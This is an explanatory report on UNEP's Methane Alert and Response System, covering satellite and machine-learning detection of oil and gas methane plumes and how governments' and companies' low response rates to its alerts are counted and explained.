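# UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System and its unanswered alerts

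## How a satellite image becomes an alert

The Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) is a free service run by the International Methane Emissions Observatory (IMEO), a unit of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). MARS analysts search satellite images for large releases of methane, so far mainly from oil and gas sites. They send an alert, which UNEP also calls a notification, to the government concerned and sometimes to the company that runs the site. Governments and companies don't have to reply, and most alerts go unanswered.

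UNEP attributes about 30 per cent of current warming to the methane that people release through energy production, waste and farming. Over 20 years, a tonne of methane traps roughly 80 times as much heat as a tonne of carbon dioxide, but it lasts only about a decade in the air, so cutting emissions slows warming within years. Oil and gas get most of the attention because methane is the main component of natural gas, so operators lose their own product when it leaks, and they can often stop a leak with cheap, familiar repairs. More than 150 countries have joined the Global Methane Pledge, which aims to cut world methane emissions by 30 per cent by 2030.

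*Artificial intelligence for methane detection* (Mateo-Garcia, Allen and colleagues, 2025) cites inventories in which the largest 10 per cent of oil and gas facilities produce about 40 per cent of the sector's emissions. Specialists call a source that releases methane at a very high rate a super-emitter, though programmes set different thresholds. One of the oldest on record was a gas disposal facility at Hassi Messaoud in Algeria, which had leaked an estimated 27,500 tonnes of methane a year since at least 1999. Researchers recognised the scale of the leak only from satellite images taken in 2021. The leak stopped in October 2024, after IMEO had sent several alerts.

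UNEP launched IMEO at the G20 meeting in November 2021 to replace generic estimates of methane emissions with measurements. It announced MARS at the UN climate conference in November 2022 and began a pilot in January 2023. During the pilot, IMEO worked out its procedures with governments and operators and published no data. The system became operational on 1 December 2023. *Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System* (Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early 2026 IMEO had sent alerts about more than 5,600 plumes from over 1,500 oil and gas sources in 34 countries. A plume is one cloud of methane in one satellite image. A source is the place or piece of equipment that emits the methane, and it can produce dozens of plumes. IMEO planned to start sending alerts about coal mines and waste sites in 2026.

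### From hotspot to facility

No satellite in orbit both watches the whole planet every day and picks out a single leaking tank, so IMEO combines two kinds. Wide-view satellites, or area flux mappers, cover much of the globe daily with coarse pixels. The best known instrument is TROPOMI, on the European satellite Sentinel-5P. Analysts average its readings over time to find hotspots, regions where methane stays above the normal level. They also look for single plumes large enough to show up directly. *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, a guide for governments that the International Energy Agency wrote with IMEO's help, says this takes a release of more than about 10 tonnes an hour. Since mid-2025 the Dutch space research institute SRON has searched TROPOMI data for such plumes and reported them to UNEP.

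IMEO uses hotspots to decide where to look more closely with the second kind of satellite, the point-source imager, which has pixels of about 30 metres and can trace a plume to a particular facility. UNEP calls this combination "tip and cue". Analysts search the archive for earlier images of the region and can request new ones from imagers such as Italy's PRISMA and Germany's EnMAP. Europe's Sentinel-2 and the American Landsat satellites together image the whole globe about every two days without requests, and their images are public.

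Each instrument has limitations. Sentinel-2 and Landsat pass over often but detect only releases above about one tonne an hour. EnMAP and PRISMA detect fainter plumes but only image places they have been pointed at. EMIT, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station, records everything it passes over, with 60-metre pixels. Some weather and fire-monitoring sensors have poor sensitivity to methane but pass over at least daily, which sometimes lets analysts time the start and end of a very large release. UNEP's *An Eye on Methane 2025* (2025), the annual report on IMEO's work, counts 17 satellites that feed alerts directly and another 18 that supply historical records, some going back to 1982. MethaneSAT, one of those 18, stopped communicating in mid-2025, but alerts continued without a break.

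Together, the satellites still miss most leaks. They detect nothing below about 100 kilograms an hour and are less reliable over the sea, mountains, snow, forest and cloud. Most pass near noon, so a valve that opens at night may never appear in the record. A leak in the Algerian desert under a clear sky is far easier to detect than one of the same size in a cloudy, wooded country. The number of alerts a government receives therefore partly reflects its country's weather and terrain, and comparisons between countries have to allow for this.

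### How an imager sees methane

Sunlight passes through the atmosphere, reflects off the ground and travels back up to the satellite. On the way, methane absorbs some of the light at particular wavelengths in the short-wave infrared, which is invisible to the eye. Ground under a methane plume therefore looks slightly darker than expected at those wavelengths and normal at others.

Instruments such as EMIT, PRISMA and EnMAP are hyperspectral, which means that they split light into hundreds of bands narrow enough to show methane's absorption pattern. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way to detect this pattern. A mathematical procedure called a matched filter compares the light from each pixel with methane's known signature and produces a map of how much methane lies above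 the background level. The map also contains false signals, usually from roads, solar panels, mountain ridges and desert dunes, because these surfaces absorb light much as methane does.

Sentinel-2 and Landsat have only a few broad bands, which are too coarse to show methane's signature. Analysts instead compare two short-wave infrared bands, one of which methane darkens much more than the other. They calculate the difference between the two bands, then subtract the same difference calculated from an earlier, cloud-free image of the same spot. The ground has mostly stayed the same between the two dates, so what remains should be the change in the air.

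*MARS-S2L*, UNEP IMEO's public documentation for this part of the system, includes a sample record of a plume in eastern Algeria. Sentinel-2 imaged the site on the morning of 13 June 2024, and the comparison image was from 3 June. The plume stretches about a kilometre to the north-north-west. According to a weather model, the wind was blowing at about 4.2 metres a second in nearly the same direction. Analysts use this kind of agreement, among other signs, to tell gas from a streak of pale rock.

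### From a plume to tonnes an hour

The satellite measures how much extra methane hangs in the air at one moment. The alert gives a rate, and to get from one to the other analysts need to know how fast the wind is clearing the gas away. Růžička and colleagues use the integrated mass enhancement method, which fits in one line:

$$Q = \frac{U \times M}{L}$$

Here *Q* is the emission rate, *M* the total mass of excess methane in the plume, *L* the plume's length scale (usually the square root of its area) and *U* an effective wind speed that analysts estimate from the wind ten metres above the ground. Dividing *L* by *U* gives the time the wind takes to replace the gas in the plume. For the plume to hold steady, the source has to emit a mass *M* of methane in that time.

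Suppose a plume covers a quarter of a square kilometre, so that *L* is 500 metres, and holds 540 kilograms of excess methane, with an effective wind of 2 metres a second. The wind clears the plume in 250 seconds, so the source must be emitting 540 kilograms in that time, which is 2.16 kilograms a second, or about 7.8 tonnes an hour. These round figures are invented, but the result is close to the estimate of 7,757 kilograms an hour in the sample record from Algeria.

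The estimate in that record has a standard deviation of 2,941 kilograms an hour, or 38 per cent. The true rate probably lies between 4.8 and 10.7 tonnes an hour, with about a one-in-three chance that it lies outside that range. Much of the uncertainty comes from the wind. A 30 per cent error in the effective wind speed produces a 30 per cent error in the rate, and the wind figure comes from a weather model, not from an instrument at the site. In 2024 IMEO had 15 commercial and academic groups measure releases of known size at a test site in France, without telling them the rates. UNEP reports that most groups detected the emissions reliably, but their estimates of the rate varied greatly, especially in weak or shifting wind.

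The IEA advises governments to treat any event above 5 tonnes an hour as urgent. The central estimate for the Algerian plume is above that threshold, but the lower end of its range is just below it. An official would do better to treat the figure as a guide to the plume's rough size than as an exact measurement.

The rate alone isn't enough to calculate how much gas escaped in total, because a single image doesn't show how long the release lasted. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues estimate that 2,776 plumes on which IMEO sent alerts released about 56,000 tonnes in total, assuming that each release lasted three hours. They call this assumption very conservative, since many of the sources were persistent. If the average were six hours, the total would double.

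### The screening models

Two sets of machine-learning models now screen the satellite images first, because IMEO's analysts could not look at every one themselves. In the first eight months of 2025 the system processed more than 220,000 images, about 96 per cent of them from Sentinel-2 and Landsat, and labelling one by hand can take up to five minutes.

The model for Sentinel-2 and Landsat images is called MARS-S2L. IMEO's team built its training and test data by labelling 87,929 images of 1,315 sites by hand, and 5,534 of the images showed emissions. The sites cover regions with an estimated 70 per cent of the world's upstream oil and gas production. The model is a U-Net, a common type of neural network that takes in an image and returns a map of the same scene. Here the map shows the probability that each pixel lies inside a plume. The model's inputs are the new image, the most similar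 cloud-free image from the previous three months, the difference between the two, a cloud mask and the wind. Because real plumes are rare, the team also inserted simulated ones into empty images during training. *AI for operational methane emitter monitoring* (2024) describes an earlier version that learned separate settings for each site. The current version uses a single model everywhere on land and a retuned copy at sea.

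To test it, Mateo-Garcia and colleagues held back every image from 2024 and used those images to compare it with two other methods. One applied a threshold to the difference between the two images, with no machine learning. The other was CH4Net, an earlier neural network from some of the same researchers. Vaughan, Mateo-García and colleagues (2024) had reported in *CH4Net* that it found 84 per cent of plumes at 23 known super-emitter sites. The new test covered 1,289 sites.

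| Method | Plumes found | Plume-free images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MARS-S2L | 79% | 8% |
| Thresholding | 79% | 69% |
| CH4Net | 47% | 10% |

At the 697 test sites that were not in its training data, MARS-S2L performed almost the same, finding 78 per cent of plumes and flagging 8 per cent of empty images. The model has therefore not simply memorised where leaks occur.

With a false alarm rate of 8 per cent, about seven in ten of the images the model flags would contain no plume, because very few images contain one. The test set had about 43,500 images and 1,813 plumes. Eight per cent of the empty images is roughly 3,300 false alarms, against some 1,400 real plumes found. The model still reduces the work, because analysts can open the highest-scoring images first. To find 500 plumes, they need to open 22 times fewer images than they would without the model, which Mateo-Garcia and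 colleagues say brings the work within reach of a team of five.

The 79 per cent is a share of the plumes that human experts had found in the same images, so a plume too faint for the experts does not count as a miss. Better evidence on faint plumes comes from experiments in which Stanford University researchers released methane at known rates as the satellites passed over. MARS-S2L detected every release above 3 tonnes an hour and raised no false alarms, but it detected only five of the thirteen releases between 0.75 and 2 tonnes an hour. By the IEA's figures, a quarter of the events MARS has observed fall below 1.5 tonnes an hour, so the system probably misses many others of that size.

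For EMIT, PRISMA and EnMAP, IMEO uses a different model, which averages the outputs of five copies of the same network. Růžička and colleagues trained each copy from a different random starting point. The copies' outputs tend to differ on unfamiliar ground, so averaging them removes many of the false alarms. On 200 complete EMIT scenes containing 311 plumes, simple thresholding of the matched-filter map detected 225 plumes and produced more than 79,000 false alarms. The five-model average detected 207 plumes and produced 1,501 false alarms, about seven for each real plume it detected. After marking the real plumes, an analyst can clear the false alarms with one click.

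MARS-S2L checks a list of about 3,800 monitored sites every morning at 06:30 GMT, while the hyperspectral model scans whole scenes and can find leaks at unlisted sites. Its designers left out location data, even though adding it reduced false alarms in tests, because the model might have learned to detect plumes only where its training data contained them. In its first eleven months, the hyperspectral model processed 25,024 scenes. Analysts verified 2,851 plumes in those scenes, and 834 of the plumes went into alerts.

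UNEP published its own assessment of this work in July 2026. UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), the UN's press release on the assessment, reports that 1.3 million satellite observations have been analysed since 2023. UNEP credits AI with letting its analysts process 12 to 15 times more data, and reports that the models had flagged 80 to 85 per cent of confirmed detections before an expert looked. The analysts must have found the remaining 15 to 20 per cent by other means, so they do more than review the plumes the software flags. The 80 to 85 per cent figure is close to the 79 per cent from the 2024 test and, like it, leaves out plumes that both the software and the analysts missed.

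### Expert review and attribution

IMEO does not send alerts based on a model alone. At least two remote-sensing experts independently check each candidate, and according to Růžička and colleagues, a third must confirm any plume that goes into an alert. The reviewers check whether cloud, smoke or a ground feature could explain the signal, whether the plume lies along the wind, and whether earlier images of the site show anything similar. Earlier and later images help most with faint plumes, because they show whether the signal stays in place, as a dune would, or moves like gas.

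Analysts next work out whose plume it is. They compare the image with maps of wells, pipelines and processing plants and with ownership databases, then pick the most likely facility and operator. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues identify this as the step that prevents full automation, because there is no complete, current global register of oil and gas ownership and assets change hands often. The alert therefore lists only a "potential" operator. The IEA tells officials to confirm the name before they contact anyone and, if the company denies the site is its own, to try other companies nearby.

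In its guide for governments, the IEA says that MARS detections are "very rarely wrong", and that if an operator arrives and finds no leak, it may have already stopped. The layers of checking make this plausible, but the guide gives no error rate, and IMEO helped to write it. A government that doubts a detection can check it, because the satellite images are public and IMEO has released much of its data and code.

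Many verified plumes never lead to an alert. The Algerian sample record is marked as not notified. By the autumn of 2025, UNEP had 10,847 oil and gas plumes on its public platform and had sent alerts about 4,058 of them. IMEO sends an alert only if the detection is recent and analysts can tie it to a facility, and many of the plumes on the platform are old ones from the archives.

### What the alert contains and who receives it

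The alert is an email with a short report attached. IMEO's standard form lists each source with its coordinates, the oil and gas basin, the date and time of each plume, the potential operator, the likely type of equipment and the number of plumes previously detected there. An appendix has the images, each with the estimated emission rate and its uncertainty. IMEO asks the recipient to acknowledge the message, check the details, and share what is known about the cause and any attempt to fix it. It also offers its own technical help and that of partners such as the World Bank.

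Since 2025 IMEO has grouped plumes by source. Before that, it sent a separate alert for each plume, and officials had to work out for themselves which alerts concerned the same source. The form also gives each source a persistency class, meaning the share of good-quality observations over the past six months that showed it emitting.

| Class | Share of good observations with emissions |
|---|---|
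| Absent | None |
| Sporadic | Up to 20% |
| Frequent | 20% to 80% |
| Persistent | 80% to 100% |
| Undetermined | Too few data |

If satellites had 25 clear views of a compressor station in six months and detected methane in ten, the station's persistency would be 40 per cent and its class "frequent". The measure separates a brief release during maintenance from an unattended leak, though it only counts emissions present when a satellite passes, usually around midday. The "frequent" class also covers a wide range, from sources that emit one day in four to those that emit three days in four.

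The alert goes first to the country's focal point, the official or body that the government has named to receive it. Some focal points are in a ministry, others in the national oil company. By the IEA's count, 24 countries and nine subnational governments had a focal point in early 2026, and they answer far more often than the rest. Where a government has not named one, IMEO writes to its permanent representative to UNEP, the diplomat who handles the country's relations with the organisation, and hopes the message reaches someone who can contact the operator.

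IMEO sends alerts directly to companies in the Oil and Gas Methane Partnership 2.0 (OGMP 2.0), UNEP's voluntary reporting scheme. Its members are moving from generic estimates of their emissions to measured ones. In 2025 it had 153 member companies, which produced 42 per cent of the world's oil and gas. Members also receive alerts about sites that they part-own but another company runs, so IMEO can use its members to reach operators outside the scheme. Other companies can ask to receive alerts. If a leak is at a non-member's site in a country without a focal point, the only alert may be an email to a diplomat.

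The IEA says alerts usually come 24 hours to 7 days after detection, while Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues say they come within 15 days of the observation. The first figure may be typical and the second a maximum. Either way, alerts come too late for short releases. On 6 June 2025, strong wind blew out a flare (a flame that burns off unwanted gas) at Zaggut in Libya, and methane escaped until the operator relit it about four hours later. IMEO counts this case among its successes, but if the alert took even a day, the usual minimum, the flare was burning again before it arrived.

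### After the alert

IMEO's case managers write again after a few days to ask whether anyone has acted, and send a feedback form about the event. Analysts keep watching the site. If an operator reports a repair, they check new images for methane before IMEO records the source as mitigated. If the plume comes back, they tell the focal point.

Thirty days after the alert, IMEO publishes the detection on UNEP's public *Eye on Methane* website, along with whether anyone has replied. The delay gives a government time to act, or at least to answer, before the public can see the event. Anyone can download the list of sources and plumes, each country's response rate and a ranking of the world's 50 largest emitters.

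Publication is the strongest pressure UNEP can apply. It has no right to inspect a site, order a repair or fine an operator, and in its standard form it "kindly" requests a reply without setting a deadline. The IEA proposes that governments close the most urgent cases in 30 days and the least urgent in 90, but this timetable is also advice. Any obligation has to come from national law or from a regulator with authority over the operator. Without such an obligation, the only consequence of ignoring an alert is an entry on a public website. By the IEA's count, only about 12 per cent of the alerts of 2025 received a response.

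## What the response rate counts

The 12 per cent comes from UNEP, which has announced a worldwide response rate three times.

| Announcement | Alerts since launch | Countries alerted | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | More than 1,200 | 28 | Just over 1% |
| October 2025 | More than 3,500 | 33 | 12% |
| June 2026 | More than 5,000 | 33 | 13% |

The latest worldwide response rate is the 13 per cent that UNEP (2026) published on 23 June. UNEP's announcement at the COP31 climate conference in Turkey on 12 November 2026, reprinted by Business News This Week (2026), gives the number of countries that answer most of their alerts but no worldwide rate. Sustainability Magazine's *The UN's Roadmap to Methane Reduction* gives 12 per cent for June alongside the same 5,000 alerts, perhaps repeating the 2025 figure.

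Governments and companies began to answer alerts during 2025. They then appear to have stopped improving, but that may be wrong, because UNEP has not said what period the later rates cover and has changed what it sends alerts about.

### What counts as a response

UNEP's *An Eye on Methane 2024* (2024) defines a response as "plume-level information provided to UNEP", meaning that the recipient has told IMEO something about that particular release. A year later UNEP described it as a reply with detailed information on the event and, where relevant, on what the recipient had done about it. The June 2026 definition is "when an alert is investigated and information is sent back to UNEP". This wording adds an investigation, but UNEP hasn't said whether it now applies a stricter test or has only rephrased the old one. If the test is stricter, the rise from 12 to 13 per cent understates the improvement.

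None of these definitions requires a repair, as the IEA notes in a footnote. An alert counts as answered if the operator writes back that the release was planned maintenance and does nothing more, but it counts as unanswered if the operator replaces a leaking valve the same afternoon without telling anyone.

Recipients may also have read an alert that they did not answer. UNEP's *IMEO 2024 Report* (2024), the full report behind the first figure, gives separate counts for alerts that recipients acknowledged and alerts on which they sent information.

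| Recipients | Plumes in alerts | Acknowledged | Information sent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 governments | 1,225 | 433 | 7 |
| 24 companies | 141 | 80 | 8 |
| Total | 1,225 | 523 | 15 |

The total is 1,225 plumes, not 1,366, because companies received alerts about plumes that IMEO had also reported to governments. The acknowledgements don't add up, because 433 and 80 make 513 and UNEP doesn't explain the extra ten. The report lists 28 countries but 29 governments, possibly because the state of New Mexico had its own focal point.

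Recipients acknowledged 43 per cent of the plumes and sent information about 1.2 per cent. The companies, all members of OGMP 2.0, sent information on about 6 per cent of the plumes they were alerted to, ten times the governments' share. After that report IMEO stopped counting acknowledgements, so nobody outside IMEO can now tell how many unanswered alerts were even opened.

News reports have often blurred these distinctions. The headlines of Argus Media's *Cop* (2024) and IntelliNews' *COP29* presented the 1 per cent as the share of leaks or alerts that led to action, although UNEP had counted replies. Down To Earth's *Only 1 per cent methane emissions alerts to governments and companies have* instead reported that just over 1 per cent of governments and companies had responded, which would be less than one of the 53 that IMEO had alerted.

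News stories misdescribed the response rate again in 2025. Withers (2025), in the Reuters story *Super-warming methane gas is being tackled too slowly, UN says*, wrote that almost 90 per cent of the leaks "are not being acknowledged". IMEO had stopped using acknowledgement as its measure a year earlier, and its last count was 43 per cent. Global Issues' *Most major methane leak alerts ignored despite climate threat* (2025) treated the 12 per cent as alerts "leading to action". Energi Media's *Fossils' response to methane leaks improves too slowly* linked the percentages to 25 cases in which emissions had fallen, but 25 is less than 1 per cent of 3,500 alerts, and 12 per cent would be about 420.

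UNEP is partly to blame. Its October 2025 report describes the remaining "almost 90 per cent" as alerts that "go unanswered", alerts that "lack follow-up" and events that "go unaddressed", but only "unanswered" fits its own definition. *Polluters Are Starting to Heed to UN Methane Warnings* (2025), a short Bloomberg story published by Energy Connects, correctly separates responses from action. It reported that more governments and companies were responding but that action was still too limited to cut emissions much.

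### The period behind each rate

The 2024 response rate is cumulative, covering alerts from the start of the pilot to 30 September 2024. In its press release, UNEP (2024) also gives two years as the period for the 1,200 alerts. Argus Media dated all of them to the first nine months of 2024, probably by confusing them with the report's separate table of detected plumes, which does cover those months.

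UNEP gives no period for the later rates. The IEA writes that 12 per cent of notifications "received replies in 2025", which reads like an annual rate. But the IEA links to UNEP's October 2025 report for the figure, and that report does not limit it to one year.

UNEP's *Data Dictionary*, which explains the columns of the downloadable plume file, does not define the response rate that UNEP reports. It lists separate columns for operator and government feedback. Government feedback is "not available" for plumes before 15 November 2024, and operator feedback for plumes before 15 December 2024, so anyone who calculates a rate from this file has to start in late 2024. IMEO clearly holds some feedback on earlier plumes, though. UNEP's separate file of country response rates has its own dictionary, which is the most likely place for a definition.

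A rough check suggests that the 12 per cent is cumulative too. In October 2025 UNEP equated the 88 per cent without a response with over 900 sources, which implies a total of a little over 1,000. By early 2026, IMEO had sent alerts about 5,600 plumes from 1,500 sources, or 3.7 plumes per source. At that ratio, the 4,058 plumes in alerts from the launch to the autumn of 2025 would have come from about 1,100 sources, which is close to UNEP's total. The 2,203 plumes that IMEO added in 2025 would have come from only about 600. The check is not conclusive, because the ratio for a single year could be quite different.

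The period covered matters most when interpreting the rise from 12 to 13 per cent. If both rates are cumulative and count alerts, recipients had answered about 420 alerts by October 2025 and 650 by June 2026. That makes 230 new answers against 1,500 new alerts, or 15 per cent. Because UNEP rounds its figures, the share could lie anywhere between about 12.5 and 18 per cent. Some of the new answers may also concern older alerts. The response rate for recent alerts could therefore be noticeably higher than the average or no higher. If the rates are annual, 13 per cent is the recent rate and little has changed.

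Any response rate also understates how many alerts will eventually get a reply, because a government that receives an alert in May and replies in July counts as silent in June. This effect was probably largest in the first count. IMEO expanded its alerts only in mid-2024 and stopped counting at the end of September, so many of the 1,225 alerts were weeks or a few months old. The IEA's suggested timetable gives governments 90 days for the least urgent cases. Late replies alone can't explain a rate of 1 per cent, since some of the alerts dated from the 2023 pilot, but they make the rise to 12 per cent look somewhat larger than it was.

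### Plumes and sources

The 1 per cent response rate for 2024 was a share of plumes. After IMEO switched to alerts by source in 2025, UNEP reported a 12 per cent response rate as a share of alerts, but elsewhere described the remaining 88 per cent as a share of sources. These shares can be very different.

In a hypothetical country with 20 sources and 50 plumes, one compressor station leaks persistently and accounts for 31 of the plumes. The other 19 sources have produced one plume each. Suppose a reply about a source counts for all its plumes.

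| What the government answers | Rate by plume | Rate by source |
|---|---|---|
| Four of the small sources | 8% | 20% |
| Only the compressor station | 62% | 5% |
| The station and four small sources | 70% | 25% |

A single letter about the compressor station raises the plume rate by 62 percentage points and the source rate by five. The quickest way to improve the plume rate is therefore to start with the worst repeat emitter, while clearing the small cases does more for the source rate. UNEP's plume file records feedback for each plume, but its data dictionary has no rule on whether one reply covers every plume from the same source, so outsiders can't be sure of reproducing either rate.

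Globally, the choice seems to make little difference so far. Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues, who work at IMEO, report feedback on more than 170 of the 1,500 sources, about 11 per cent, which is close to UNEP's 12 and 13 per cent. The agreement may be a coincidence, and it doesn't show whether the choice matters for individual countries, where one persistent source can dominate the count, as in the example.

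Neither method accounts for how much gas escapes. A reply about a release of one tonne an hour counts as much as one about a release of 20. The plume file lists an estimated emission rate for each plume, so a researcher could weight the answers by size, at least for plumes since late 2024. The weighted rate might be higher or lower than 13 per cent, depending on whether operators are quicker to explain their largest releases.

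### Countries at 80 per cent

In June 2026 UNEP announced that ten countries had reached a response rate of 80 per cent, the level it wants to help countries reach by 2030. By November, 13 countries had reached that level, and nine of them had reached 100 per cent. More countries meet the looser test of having given IMEO feedback. By early 2026, 18 of the 34 countries it had alerted had done so.

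UNEP did not name any of the ten in its June announcement. In October 2025 it had listed Argentina, Oman and Yemen as close to 100 per cent, and in early 2026 the IEA said the same of Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Yemen. In its November announcement, UNEP named Azerbaijan, Canada, Iraq and Libya as new. If the earlier five all stayed above 80 per cent, four of the 13 are not named in any of these sources.

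Ten countries plus four new ones should make 14. ABC Color's *Países y operadores petroleros y gasísticos logran un "avance real" para reducir* (2026), a Spanish-language report on the same announcement, has the same numbers, so the discrepancy isn't a copying error in one reprint. UNEP doesn't explain it. Most likely, a country fell below 80 per cent between June and November, which can easily happen where alerts are few. A country that has answered three alerts out of three drops to 75 per cent if it misses the fourth. UNEP may also have corrected its June count.

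The number of alerts a country receives strongly affects its chance of making the list. By the end of September 2024, UNEP had sent Turkmenistan alerts about 388 plumes, the United States 178, Iran 112 and Algeria 111. China had received two. Jordan, Mozambique and Qatar had received one each, so their response rates could only be 0 or 100 per cent.

If officials everywhere were equally diligent and each alert independently had a 70 per cent chance of an answer, a country with two alerts would have a 49 per cent chance of a perfect response rate (0.7 × 0.7). A country with ten alerts would have a 38 per cent chance of reaching 80 per cent and only a 3 per cent chance of a perfect rate. With 100 alerts, the chance of reaching 80 per cent would be about 2 per cent, and a perfect rate would be practically impossible. Real answers are not independent, since a government with a working procedure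 tends to answer everything. But that procedure also takes far more work for hundreds of alerts than for two.

The IEA found that nine of the 14 alerted countries without a focal point had a response rate of 0 per cent. Some of these countries may have ignored many alerts, while others may have received only one or two and not responded.

Some countries on the list did have a substantial number of alerts to answer. By September 2024, Iraq had received 65 (the fifth-highest number), Azerbaijan 32 and Mexico 27. Canada was not on the 2024 list at all, so its rate is based on alerts from the two years since.

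If the ten countries of June 2026 answered at least 80 per cent of their alerts, and the worldwide rate was 13 per cent, they received at most about 16 per cent of the world's alerts. With a larger share, their answers alone would have put the worldwide rate above 13 per cent. This assumes that UNEP calculates the country rates and the worldwide rate in the same way. Turkmenistan received 32 per cent of the alerts up to September 2024, so unless its share has since halved, it was not among the ten.

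A few large recipients therefore largely determine the worldwide rate. In the 2024 count, if Argentina, Oman and Yemen had answered all 27 of their alerts, the rate would have risen by about two percentage points. If Turkmenistan had answered all of its alerts, the rate would have risen from 1 per cent to about a third. More countries that receive few alerts can reach an 80 per cent response rate for years while the worldwide rate barely changes.

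The same problem affects the best-known comparison between countries. The IEA reports that nearly a third of sources get a response in countries with a focal point, against 2 per cent in countries without one. Countries that had a focal point by October 2025 had received about 79 per cent of the alerts up to September 2024. If the shares are still similar and both rates apply to alerts, the worldwide rate should be about 26 per cent, twice what UNEP reports. The difference may arise because the IEA averages the countries' own rates, which would give Yemen, with eight alerts in the 2024 count, as much weight as Turkmenistan, with 388. A larger share of alerts may also now go to countries without focal points. Countries with a focal point do respond more often, but the size of the gap depends on a calculation that the IEA does not explain.

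## Three explanations for the silence

By any count, most alerts go unanswered, and people who work on methane explain this in three ways. Some think many governments can't answer because no official has the job, the training or a procedure to follow. Others think governments and companies could answer but won't until the law requires it. IMEO's scientists point out that many releases were legal or soon over, so a low response rate doesn't mean operators are neglecting most of the leaks. These explanations are compatible, and the IEA's guide for governments includes parts of all three.

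### Governments that can't answer

UNEP, the IEA and Bloomberg Philanthropies, the charity of the American businessman Michael Bloomberg, mainly attribute the unanswered alerts to governments lacking the means to respond. When UNEP and Bloomberg Philanthropies announced the 80 per cent goal in June 2026, they promised to train officials to interpret alerts, work directly with national oil companies and make the data easier to use. Bloomberg argued that the world already has the data it needs to stop leaks and that countries now need help acting on it.

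The procedure that the IEA recommends gives an idea of how much a government must have in place. These are the steps and the time limits for the most urgent cases:

1. An official takes charge of the alert and decides how urgent it is (one day).
2. The official confirms which company runs the site and contacts it (one day).
3. The company looks for the source, repairs it or plans a repair, and returns a form (ten days).
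4. The official checks the company's account (ten days).
5. The official records the case and reports to IMEO (eight days).

An alert can stall at any of these steps. The IEA warns that some governments have no accurate list of their oil and gas sites or of the companies that run them. If each step succeeded two times in three, independently of the others, an alert would have a (2/3)⁵, or about 13 per cent, chance of getting through all five, which happens to equal the worldwide response rate. These odds are invented, but they show that the rate can be very low even if nobody is indifferent. Making one step certain, say by naming a focal point, would raise the rate only to about 20 per cent. To reach 80 per cent, each step would have to succeed about 96 times in 100.

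IMEO's note about a large methane release in New Mexico reached the US State Department, which forwarded it to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to a Bloomberg investigation published in The Japan Times (2024). Satellites recorded methane at the site ten more times in the following months. The state regulator responsible for methane said it knew nothing about the releases until journalists called in April 2024. By October 2025 New Mexico had its own focal point, so a similar alert should now reach the state directly. But the missing state contact doesn't fully explain the lack of response, because the EPA did receive the note, and the documents Bloomberg obtained don't show what it did, if anything.

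UNEP's favourite counterexample is Yemen, where it says the focal point, who works in the national oil company, investigates every alert without methane detection equipment. In Kazakhstan, a crew used soap foam to find a leaking valve. These cases suggest that a named official and some training may matter more than money or technology. UNEP also credits its own contact with governments for part of the rise in the response rate from 1 to 12 per cent.

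UNEP's executive director, Inger Andersen, nevertheless said in June 2026 that "inaction is not an oversight — it is a choice" now that satellites can show leaks almost as they happen. This seems to contradict UNEP's offer of training, since a government that lacks the means to act hasn't chosen to do nothing. But in a statement quoted by New Energy World, an Energy Institute magazine, UNEP attributed low response rates to technical barriers in some countries and to a need to give methane higher priority in others.

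UNEP relies on publicity to influence countries that could act but don't, and it updates their public response rates every month, according to its *Satellite Monitoring* page. The IEA adds that governments have an incentive to work with IMEO because doing so can show the public that their efforts are credible. Publicity can only work on governments and companies that care about their image, and supporters of binding rules doubt that enough of them do.

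### Nobody has to answer

The case for a legal duty rests on incentives. An operator that replies to an alert spends staff time and puts on record a release that a regulator or investor might ask about. If it ignores the alert, the worst consequence is an entry on UNEP's website. Many leaks continue even though stopping them should often pay for itself. In September 2025 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited an IEA estimate that fossil fuel operations could cut 40 per cent of their methane emissions at no net cost, though a newer IEA estimate is about 30 per cent. If information and self-interest were enough, companies would already have made many of these repairs. Defenders of the voluntary system can reply that companies need alerts because they can't save gas they don't know they are losing.

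The campaign group Earthworks, which films oil and gas pollution with infrared cameras, applies the argument to MARS. It cites UNEP's figure of a 2 per cent response rate for the United States and concludes that "without proper accountability, polluters will continue to pollute". A lack of capacity does not easily explain the US rate, because the country has a federal focal point and two state ones, and its companies have the equipment to find leaks. Earthworks wants governments to enforce limits, and complains that the EPA stopped enforcing its methane rules for oil and gas in March 2025.

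The political leaders who want a binding agreement make a broader claim, about cutting emissions in general. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the COP28 climate conference in December 2023 that voluntary commitments from oil and gas companies were not enough, Argus Media reported. In New York in September 2025 she called for a legally binding global agreement. *Heads of State Call for Mandatory Methane Mitigation* (2025), published by IGSD, an advocacy group that campaigns for such a treaty, records support from three other leaders. President Emmanuel Macron of France asked for binding objectives. President Wesley Simina of Micronesia argued that voluntary pledges were failing and that nobody could hold polluters to account without mandatory measures. Feleti Teo, the prime minister of Tuvalu, said that the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on climate change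 had already made inaction unlawful.

Barbados took the request to COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025. At a methane summit there, its ambassador Liz Thompson asked governments to spend the next year preparing a proposal for COP31 that could lead to a legally binding agreement. *A Turning Point for Methane*, the COP30 organisers' account, also describes a voluntary statement that seven countries signed at the summit, with goals such as ending routine flaring and venting by 2030.

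A year later there was still no treaty, and Mottley again called for a route to one, as Anderson (2026) reported in *France Seeks Near-Zero Methane Target For Oil And Gas In COP31 Deal*. France wanted the conference's main decision to ask the oil and gas industry for near-zero methane emissions relative to output by 2030. Neither request succeeded. COP31 ended without a main decision because governments could not agree on fossil fuels in general, the Mail & Guardian reported in *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). Even a voluntary declaration that week urging governments to turn their methane pledges into policies and regulations had only seven initial endorsers.

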